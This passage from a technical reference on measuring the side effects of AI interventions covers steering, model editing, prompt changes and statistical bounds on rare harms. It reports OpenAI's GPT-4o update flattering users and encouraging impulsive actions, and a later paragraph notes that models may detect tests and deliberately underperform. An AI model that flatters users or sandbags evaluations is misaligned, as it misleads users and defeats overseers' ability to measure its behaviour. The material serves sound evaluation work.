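| Edited with ROME (one layer) | 79% | 33% |
| Edited with MEMIT (several layers) | 82% | 40% |
| Edited by constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |

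MEMIT appeared to lower the score by only 1 point on the standard questions, but the drop was 23 points when one extra sentence in the prompt mentioned the edited fact. The ranking also changed. MEMIT had the fewest side effects on the standard questions, but constrained fine-tuning had the fewest once the sentence was added. A clean result on CounterFact therefore showed only that neighbouring facts were preserved when the prompt had not just mentioned the edited one. People often mention a subject and then ask about something related, which the benchmark did not test.

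Tests also commonly leave out languages other than English. SteerScope, a test suite published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, applies 15 metrics to 23 methods and compares 13 of those methods across languages on a two-billion-parameter model. Besides the loss of relevance in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that fluency fell further than in English for 9 of the 13 methods. They compared each steered model with the unsteered one in the same language, so the model being weaker outside English does not by itself explain these losses.

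One of the 13 methods builds its vector from a difference of average activations, much as the developer built the concision vector. On a scale from 0 to 2, it strengthened the target concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. Relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who checked only that the assistant's Portuguese answers had become shorter could miss side effects more than twice as large as those in English. The target concepts came from a general list and the model was small, so the exact figures may not apply to concision in a larger model.

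### Scoring rules that hide the damage

A set of tests can include the right prompts and still miss a side effect in the model's answers. CounterFact's usual score checks only whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the one introduced by the edit. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the museum also raised the model's scores for related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect. They instead measure the divergence between all the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit.

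A year later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that scoring could miss far more serious damage. A single edit could destroy a model's general abilities. After they used ROME to edit a six-billion-parameter model to state that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, it could no longer write coherent text. They looked for such cases using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and counted any edited model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed. Single ROME edits from CounterFact collapsed GPT-2-XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21.

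Model-editing researchers have measured side effects with a score called locality, which is based on whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. One edit to GPT-2-XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Its locality score was a perfect 1, but the model's perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and its accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 71% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 for locality but left both perplexity and common-sense accuracy almost unchanged. Locality missed the damage from the first edit and overstated the damage from the second because it uses a small sample of unrelated questions, each answered in a few words.

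Averaging also helped to hide the problem. In an average over every CounterFact edit, each applied separately, 85 collapses would account for fewer than 1 in 250 results. Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the collapses because they tested only a sample of edits or reported averages. The average supported a claim about typical edits, but a user who needs to change one fact could easily mistake it for an assurance about that edit.

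Composite scores create the same difficulty across behaviours. SteerScope's overall side-effect score is the average of eleven measures, each divided by its range. A composite loss of 0.09 could therefore mean a small decline on every measure, or a complete loss on one and no change in the other ten. Yang and colleagues also report each measure separately, and the ranking of methods differs from measure to measure.

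A score can even improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate metrics did not show the difference. Similarly, the developer of the concise assistant could see fewer complaints per customer because the short answers drove the most demanding customers away.

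### Strengths that nobody tried

A developer might test the concision vector at a low strength, ship it, and increase the strength a month later because customers still find the answers too long. The original tests don't cover the new strength, and the tests by Yang and colleagues give reason to expect larger side effects there. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods in SteerScope, raised the target score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the two-billion-parameter model and by 1.30 in the nine-billion-parameter model, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

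Extrapolating from a weak setting could mislead the developer about the direction of an effect as well as its size, because a gain at low strength might become a loss at high strength. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved other behaviours, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. The gains therefore depended on the vector's direction and were not a general benefit of small disturbances.

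Some methods don't even have a fixed strength. A-PSR adjusts its push from token to token according to the model's activations. The JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues tested does so by a simple rule. If u is the vector's direction, h the current activation and z̄ the average component along u for prompts that ask for JSON, then the amount added is

c = z̄ − h · u

The method pushes harder the further an activation falls below the level typical of JSON requests. An unusual prompt could therefore receive a stronger push than any prompt in the test battery, even if the developer hasn't changed any settings. For methods like this, it makes sense to record the range of pushes the battery produced, so that a stronger push during use can trigger an alert.

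Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes. This doesn't cover changes a developer might make elsewhere in the deployment.

### When several changes ship together

Most batteries test one change at a time. Suppose that a line asking for concision changes a score by a when the developer adds it to the old prompt, and that a second new line changes it by b. With both lines in place the total is

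total change = a + b + i

where i is the interaction, the part that appears only when both are present. If each line alone costs half a point and the two together cost 3 points, the interaction accounts for 2 of the 3. Adding each line separately to the old prompt measures a and b but never i. Removing the concision line from the finished prompt measures a + i, which is what the line costs in the prompt that customers use.

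Anthropic's verbosity instruction, described earlier, seems to have been a case like this. It limited the coding assistant to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The company found the 3% drop by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, and the drop appeared in both models it reports. Anthropic gives no sample sizes for the weeks of clean tests on which it based the launch, so those tests may also have been too small to detect a 3% drop.

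Two other changes also caused problems that spring. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort. Its tests did show slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, along with much faster answers, but users disliked the change and the company reversed it. In late March, it changed the software to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.

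The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, which the test inputs did not cover. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing builds meant for customers. An interaction between changes can therefore hide a side effect as well as cause one. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

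OpenAI had a related problem a year earlier with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update was broader than an intervention as this reference uses the term, because it combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

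OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It presents this as a judgement and does not report an experiment that isolated each change's effect.

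OpenAI launched the update because it had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users. The offline results were evidence about the abilities and behaviours they covered, and the A/B test was evidence that those users liked the model. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems.

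The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy. OpenAI's trials use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The thumbs ratings had also served as a reward in training, so the trial measured part of what the training had optimised. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they were right to approve.

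Interactions can also build up when a developer makes the same kind of change repeatedly. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 107 edits in sequence to Llama-2-7B, which scored 78.5% on the common-sense test before editing and 78.0% after 107 ordinary edits with ROME. When they instead used the 107 edits that had caused a collapse in at least one of their models, it scored 54.0%. With constrained fine-tuning, even the ordinary sequence reduced its score to 57.6%. Testing each edit on a fresh copy of the model would miss this cumulative damage.

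### Would a longer list have been enough?

Wider sets of tests did catch several of these side effects. Anthropic found the harm from the verbosity instruction by running broader evaluations. Adding one sentence to the test prompts revealed the side effects of factual edits, and measuring perplexity on just 50 ordinary sentences was enough to identify the collapsed models. Once a gap in testing is known, it is often easy to close. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the coding assistant's system prompt. A developer releasing a concise assistant today has little excuse for omitting tests of jailbreaks, other languages or flattery.

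Known gaps can also guide the design of the intervention. In a preliminary experiment, Xiong and colleagues derived a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. This vector kept the original's benefit and weakened safety less. Goyal and Daumé are more cautious about tuning a vector on jailbreaks, because the result may not protect against new ones. The examples behind their own vectors included refusals of harmful requests, but the vectors still failed on disguised requests.

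However, the wider test often came after someone already suspected a problem. Anthropic, for example, ran its broader evaluations while investigating complaints from users. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark depends on people inspecting failures by hand, which is slow and expensive. The published cases are a biased sample because they include only side effects that somebody eventually found. They can show that wider batteries catch more, but they can't be used to estimate how many side effects remain undetected.

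The amount of testing required also limits the list. A battery of 30 behaviours in five languages at three strengths has 450 combinations. At the 1,500 questions per behaviour that the developer needed earlier for a 2-point margin, each of the two assistants would have to answer 675,000 questions, before any tests of interactions with other changes. To save resources, SteerScope ran its more demanding benchmarks on only 50 of its 500 target concepts, and trained and tested full fine-tuning on only 20.

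Testing without a fixed list can catch some of the side effects that a clean set of tests misses. Before OpenAI launched the new GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company later concluded that it should have listened to them more. OpenAI now says it will block a launch on such judgements even when the metrics look good, and it plans to let volunteers try some models early. Anthropic plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce the assistant's intelligence. Both approaches expose the model to prompts that a fixed list might never include. They still depend on someone recognising the side effect, and Anthropic found the first complaints, in March, hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback.

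## How can the rate of side effects be bounded for a stated use?

To bound how often side effects occur in use, the developer needs a random sample of the traffic that the claim covers, because a longer list of tests doesn't give that rate. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 customer messages at random from September, gets one answer to each from the concise assistant and one from the unmodified assistant, and finds no side effect in any pair. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, that side effects occur in at most 0.1% of answers to messages like September's. The claim depends on the rule for counting side effects, the judge that applies it, and how the developer drew the sample.

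### Counting side effects in pairs of answers

A simple rule counts a pair if the concise answer omits a safety warning that the question calls for and the unmodified answer includes. A fuller rule would list several such faults and count a pair with any of them.

Some pairs will meet this rule by chance, because two runs of the same assistant can give different answers. If the unmodified assistant omits a needed warning 1% of the time, two runs of it on the same 3,000 questions will produce about 30 pairs in which only the second answer lacks the warning. A developer who counted such pairs as side effects would therefore count about 30 even with no intervention.

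The remedy is to count the opposite pairs as well. If b is the number of pairs in which only the concise assistant omits the warning, and c the number in which only the unmodified one does, then

increase in the omission rate = (b − c) / n

With b = 20, c = 12 and n = 3,000, the increase is 0.27 percentage points. The earlier formula for paired answers gives a standard error of 0.19 points, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.58 points. Ignoring the 12 opposite pairs would raise the limit to 0.97 points.

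Gains and losses can cancel out in the net figure, as flips can. To see whether the vector made the answers to particular questions worse, the developer can run both assistants ten more times on each of the 20 flagged questions. If an omission recurs in every answer with the vector and in none without it, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When b is zero, no subtraction is needed. The increase can't be larger than the rate of pairs in which only the concise assistant fails, so a bound on that rate also bounds the increase.

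### What a clean sample can prove

If a share p of all pairs would show a side effect, the probability that n independent pairs show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 pairs this gives 0.0998%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper that Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote for doctors interpreting a trial in which nothing had gone wrong.

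If the sample contains k side effects, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. It finds the p at which k or fewer side effects would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. When k = 0, the sum has a single term and reduces to the formula above. The table applies it to 3,000 pairs and to an assistant that gives a million answers a day.

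| Side effects found in 3,000 pairs | Upper bound on the rate | Side effects a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| 20 | 0.97% | 9,700 |

Even a clean sample is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 side effects a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean pairs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the bound.

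Published bounds are not always comparable. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two-sided version of Clopper-Pearson, which splits the allowed error between an upper and a lower limit. With this version, 3,000 clean pairs give an upper limit of 0.12% at 95% confidence. A developer who only wants an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to it, but should report that the bound is one-sided.

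If the developer finds a side effect and adjusts the vector until it disappears, the developer needs a fresh sample of messages for the retest. A clean result on the same 3,000 messages would no longer support the 0.1% bound, because the developer used those messages to choose the vector.

### How strong is the evidence?

The same equation also gives the probability that a flawed model passes. For a fixed rate p, this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. If the concise assistant causes a side effect in 1 answer in 10,000, or 100 a day, a sample of 3,000 pairs will still show no side effects 74% of the time. Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such requests has a 0.5% chance of giving none on the test, but at a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%. Setting the probability to 5% and solving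 for p gives the zero-event bound again, so these figures agree with the older statistics.

Kaur also measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two candidate rates, a worrying one p₁ and an acceptable one p₀:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The further Λ falls below 1, the more a clean result favours the acceptable rate. Kaur usually sets p₀ at half of p₁. For 520 clean requests and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, so the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so the same clean result is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. The developer's 3,000 clean pairs settle the choice between 1% and 0.5% beyond reasonable doubt, but they shift the odds between 0.01% and 0.005% by a factor of only 1.16.

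Clean results are strong evidence against common harms. How strong the evidence has to be depends on the prior odds and how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs evidence that raises the odds of safety by a factor of 100. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

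Kaur correctly calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. This is easy to misread, because a 1% rate should produce about five harms in 520 requests, so seeing just one is also evidence for the lower rate. By Kaur's formulas, only a worrying rate between about 0.13% and 0.27% makes a single harm count against the model yet carry less evidence than a clean result. The ratio also compares only two rates, and learning that the rate is probably 0.5% rather than 1% is of little use if 0.5% is still too high. The upper bound is a better figure for a release note because it doesn't require choosing alternative rates to compare.

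Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, an expert would provoke a serious fault 90% of the time if the assistant had an unacceptable weakness and 10% of the time if it didn't, so a failed attempt shifts the odds towards the assistant being acceptable by a factor of 9. If the expert would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable assistant, the factor drops to 1.5. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. Estimating the 90% requires a reference model known to have the weakness, and Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate against them. The sample of ordinary messages is still needed, because a failed attack gives no estimate of how often ordinary customers would run into the fault.

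### When the judge misses side effects

Nobody wants to read 3,000 pairs of answers, so the judge is usually another language model. If it catches only 80% of real side effects, then the bound of 0.1% applies to the side effects it catches, and the bound on all of them is

0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%

The developer can estimate the judge's 80% detection rate by planting known side effects, as in the positive control described earlier, but that estimate is also uncertain. If the judge catches 80 of 100 planted omissions, the 95% interval for its true detection rate is 71% to 87%. Splitting the allowed 5% error equally between the sample and the judge gives a combined bound of about 0.17% on the rate of side effects.

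Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Deleting a whole sentence leaves an obvious gap, whereas a concise assistant might shorten "unplug the machine before you open it" to "take care when opening". It is sensible to have a person check some of the pairs that the judge passed, but this probably won't show whether the judge misses real side effects. If it misses 1 side effect in every 5,000 pairs, someone who reads 300 pairs will probably find nothing.

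False alarms are less dangerous because leaving them in makes the bound too high rather than too low. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of pairs will produce about 30 flags in a clean sample. A reviewer can remove them, ideally without knowing which assistant wrote which answer, although a concise assistant is easy to recognize by the length of its answers. Kaur points out that a judge that flags borderline answers will report a higher rate for the same model, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same flagging rule.

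### Repeated and clustered prompts

These formulas, like the equivalence tests, require independent pairs. A simple random sample of messages meets this condition even if customers often ask the same thing. Pairs are not independent when prompts enter the sample in groups, for example when the developer draws 300 conversations and uses ten messages from each, or writes 300 questions and has a model reword each one ten times. Messages from the same group tend to succeed or fail together, as repeated answers to one question do.

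Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 3,000 messages are then worth about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.19%. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation and recommends a model of the grouped counts instead.

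Another difficulty is that a clean sample contains no side effects from which to estimate how strongly they cluster. Unless the developer has another source for ρ, it is safest to count groups. Three hundred clean conversations show that at most 1% of conversations contain a side effect, and with ten messages in each, the rate per message can't be higher than that.

Developers should report what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test on 328 prompts with five responses to each. For four prompts, at least one response was judged worse than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged worse.

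For a rate claim, testing 3,000 messages with one answer each is better than testing 300 messages with ten, because it covers more of what customers ask. Sampling many answers per message can reveal rare failures, though. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Users would see harmful answers far less often than that, because a request counts towards the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 answers is harmful. The result does show that the developer must test with the same randomness customers get.

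### When the traffic changes

Suppose that 1% of September's messages contained pasted error logs, and that after a software update 20% do. The upper bound from the September sample is side effects in 0.1% of all answers, and all of these could be in answers to messages with error logs. The rate for those messages would then be 0.1% / 1% = 10%. At 20% of traffic, they would produce side effects in 2% of all answers, twenty times the original bound.

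The sample can't rule this out, because it contained only about 30 messages with error logs, and 30 clean pairs bound the rate at no better than 9.5%. In general,

new bound = old bound × the largest value of (new share / old share)

taken over every kind of message. If a kind was absent from the sample, its old share is zero and there is no bound at all. Kaur makes the same point formally: without some assumption that links test prompts to real ones, a clean result on the former places no limit on harm in the latter. The Portuguese-speaking customers who arrived in October are an example.

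The developer can prepare for a change in the mix of traffic by oversampling some kinds of message. If 3,000 pairs with error logs show no side effects, the bound on the rate for such messages is 0.1%, whatever their share of traffic becomes. This works only for changes that the developer can foresee.

Public test sets are a poor substitute for real traffic. When Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

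Small changes in wording can affect a model's behavior as much as a new topic. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was less than one in a million, but for the worst of the 25 paraphrases it was 19%. A sample of real messages includes such variation in the proportions that occur in use, whereas a developer who writes the questions will probably stick to one or two styles.

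### Replaying real traffic

Running both assistants on stored messages from September replays production traffic, which is the most direct way to match the test to the use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. They concede that this doesn't account for changes over time, new uses that people find as models improve, or attackers who adapt to the model.

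Replay also can't show how a conversation with the concise assistant would have continued, because the customers in the September conversations were replying to the unmodified assistant. If the concise assistant's first answer leaves out a step, a real customer will ask about it, but the stored conversation continues as if the step had been there. The developer can still compare the two assistants' next answers at any point in a stored conversation. To compare whole conversations, the developer has to give the concise assistant to randomly chosen customers and keep the rest on the old one. This exposes the chosen customers to any side effects. It also rules out pairwise counting, so the developer has to compare the two groups' overall rates, which requires far more conversations.

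Some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. Comparison with the unmodified assistant is not a sufficient check, because both assistants might behave well in the test and differ only in use. In the formula above, answers given when the model detects no test would be traffic missing from the sample, so the clean result would not limit the rate of side effects in them. Replaying real messages makes the test harder to detect, but a model might still notice that the dates are old or that the refund system returns canned replies.

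### Estimating rates too small to sample

A bound of one in a million requires judging 3 million pairs, which few developers can do. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer runs by making extra assumptions.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They used very small models of one, two and four layers, with strings of randomly chosen tokens as input. To get known answers, they ran each model about 4 billion times on each type of input and found tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

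One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event common and gives each one a weight to correct for this:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · E(x)

Here p(x) is the input's probability under the real distribution, q(x) is its probability under the substitute, and E(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but the search has to find some inputs that cause the event. The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without finding any. Its main version records the model's activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n runs into n² artificial activations, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

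Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. But many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They scored the raw estimates with a measure that can handle zeros, and the ranking reversed. When the measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the average loss on the four-layer model was 380 and 707 for the two versions of importance sampling, and 47 for extrapolation. Importance sampling often found no input that caused the rarest events, and so returned zero. This error is especially serious for a developer who wants to claim a low rate,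 because it makes the side effect look rarer than it is.

Parulekar and Liu's method scored 28. It reaches a rare event through a series of easier thresholds and multiplies the probabilities, so six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. It samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and its accuracy depends heavily on that fit. On the hardest type of input, 1 of 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low, compared with 11 of 12 when the method used a normal distribution, which has thinner tails. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it was the better method when the measure penalised underestimates more heavily. Neither method is precise, and in repeated runs the standard deviation of the errors across tokens was 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude for extrapolation and 0.7 to 3.1 for Parulekar and Liu's method. They describe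 their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and nobody knows yet whether the results hold for models with more than four layers.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They fix the prompt and steer the model towards harmful answers, which makes such answers common enough to sample. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The developer could do the same by doubling the strength of the concision vector. If an answer without the warning has a probability of one in a million at the shipped strength and one in a thousand at double strength, each appearance in the double-strength sample counts as a thousandth of a side effect.

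The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn prompts and models that don't reason before answering. They checked its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts for which those samples contained no harm, so the accuracy of much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, is largely untested. If the doubled vector rarely produces the kind of side effect that occurs at the shipped strength, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error.

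This kind of importance sampling reduces the number of answers that must be sampled, but not the number of prompts that must be tested. Jones and colleagues try to forecast behaviour on untested prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

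Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test sample, and the test and deployment prompts always came from the same distribution.

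Angell and colleagues report reliable forecasts when they combine this approach with their own estimates, but their test was easier than it sounds. They split the paraphrased requests at random, 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so most of the prompts used for checking were rewordings of requests already used for fitting.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers, rather than an estimate, and the limit is certain to hold given the judge's verdicts. They search a tree of possible answers to one prompt, in which each branch is a possible next token, and steer the search towards harmful answers. The exact probability of each answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the total for the harmful answers they find can't exceed the true rate. A poor search makes the limit less useful, but the limit still holds. If the developer finds three answers without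 the warning, with probabilities of 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.01%, the concise assistant omits the warning at least 0.08% of the time on that prompt.

This is a lower limit, so it can refute a claim of no side effects but can't support one. To refute the claim, the developer must also show that the unmodified assistant omits the warning less often. The developer could get an upper limit from the same tree by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtracting the total from 100%. But to prove a rate below 0.1%, the search would have to find harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9% of the probability, and an answer of even a few sentences has far too many possible wordings for that.

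## Can a bound cover side effects nobody thought to test for?

To bound the rate of side effects, the developer had to write down which faults count. If the concise assistant starts recommending a competitor's spare parts and the rule covers only missing warnings, those recommendations don't add to the count. A developer can avoid listing faults by measuring how much the two assistants' answers differ overall, or by searching for differences without deciding in advance what to look for. Measuring the overall difference gives a guarantee that covers every behaviour but is very loose for rare ones. Searching finds specific side effects, but it's hard to know how many it misses.

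### A limit on every behaviour at once

For a given prompt, an assistant has some probability of giving each possible answer. Total variation, which Almeida Felicio used to compare next-token probabilities, works for whole answers too:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the probability that the concise assistant gives the answer y, Q(y) is the same probability for the unmodified assistant, and the sum runs over every possible answer. The total variation is also the largest change in the frequency of any behaviour, where a behaviour can be any set of answers, such as all those that omit a safety warning or all those that mention a competitor. If the total variation is 0.1, no behaviour's frequency differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two assistants, even if nobody has thought of that behaviour.

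There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum, so developers usually measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

KL = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

This takes the answers that the concise assistant gives and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each one is from the concise assistant than from the unmodified one. It is zero if the two are identical, and its unit is the nat. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up and the developer can measure the divergence one token at a time. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the total variation:

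TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Suppose the KL is 0.00004 nats per token and answers are 500 tokens long. The KL per answer is then 0.02 nats, and √(0.02 / 2) = 0.1, so no behaviour's frequency can have shifted by more than 10 percentage points.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a list of behaviours, but it holds only for a stated distribution of prompts, because the KL of 0.02 is an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts accounted for all of it, the KL on those prompts would be 2, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit how much the model's output distribution could change.

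A more basic problem is that the guarantee also limits changes in the target behaviour. If the concision vector raises the share of answers under 100 words from 30% to 90%, the total variation is at least 0.6 and the KL at least 0.72, so a vector that works can't pass. The comparison is useful only on prompts where the intervention should do nothing. The developer could run it on questions that the unmodified assistant already answers in one sentence, and someone who edits a fact could run it on prompts unrelated to that fact.

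### Why rare harms escape the limit

Ten percentage points is a tolerable limit on changes in how often the assistant says "certainly", but it would allow a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers to rise to about 1,000 in 10,000.

The same KL gives a better limit for rare events if the developer sorts answers into harmful and harmless ones, because sorting can't increase the divergence. With a harm rate of 0.0001 in the unmodified assistant and h in the concise one,

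h · ln(h / 0.0001) + (1 − h) · ln[(1 − h) / 0.9999] ≤ 0.02

The largest h that satisfies this is about 0.63%, so the harm could still become 63 times as common. If the developer had made the comparison in the other direction, averaging over the unmodified assistant's answers, and got the same 0.02, the limit would be about 2%.

A bound on the largest likelihood ratio is much more useful for rare harms. Suppose that no answer is more than c times as likely from the concise assistant as from the unmodified one:

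P(y) ≤ c · Q(y) for every answer y

If an intervention makes no answer more than c times as likely as before, every behaviour is at most c times as frequent as before. With c = 1.2, a harm that occurred once in 10,000 answers occurs at most 1.2 times in 10,000. The bound also covers omissions, because it applies to any set of answers, including those that leave out a warning.

Sampling can rarely establish such a bound, because a sample shows the ratio only for the answers it contains. Suppose the unmodified assistant gives a certain harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the concise one gives it with a probability of one in 10,000. The ratio is 100,000, but a sample of 3,000 answers would probably not include this one, and it would add only about 0.001 nats to the KL. The developer would have to build the limit into the intervention instead. To keep c at 1.2 over 500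 tokens with the same limit at each token, no token's probability could rise by more than about 0.04% of its value.

### Do two models give the same outputs?

Measuring KL requires token probabilities from both models. Someone who can only read the answers can still test whether the models differ, and customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company have a reason to, since the company may have compressed or altered it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw several answers to each prompt from both models. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

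(average similarity within model A) + (average similarity within model B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

This is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions. It averages zero for identical models. To see how large it gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two models many times and recompute it each time.

Gao and colleagues used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and sampled about 10 continuations of up to 50 tokens per opening from each model. At the 5% significance level, their test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or watermarked output. Its power was much lower against weights stored at 16-bit precision, the mildest compression. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

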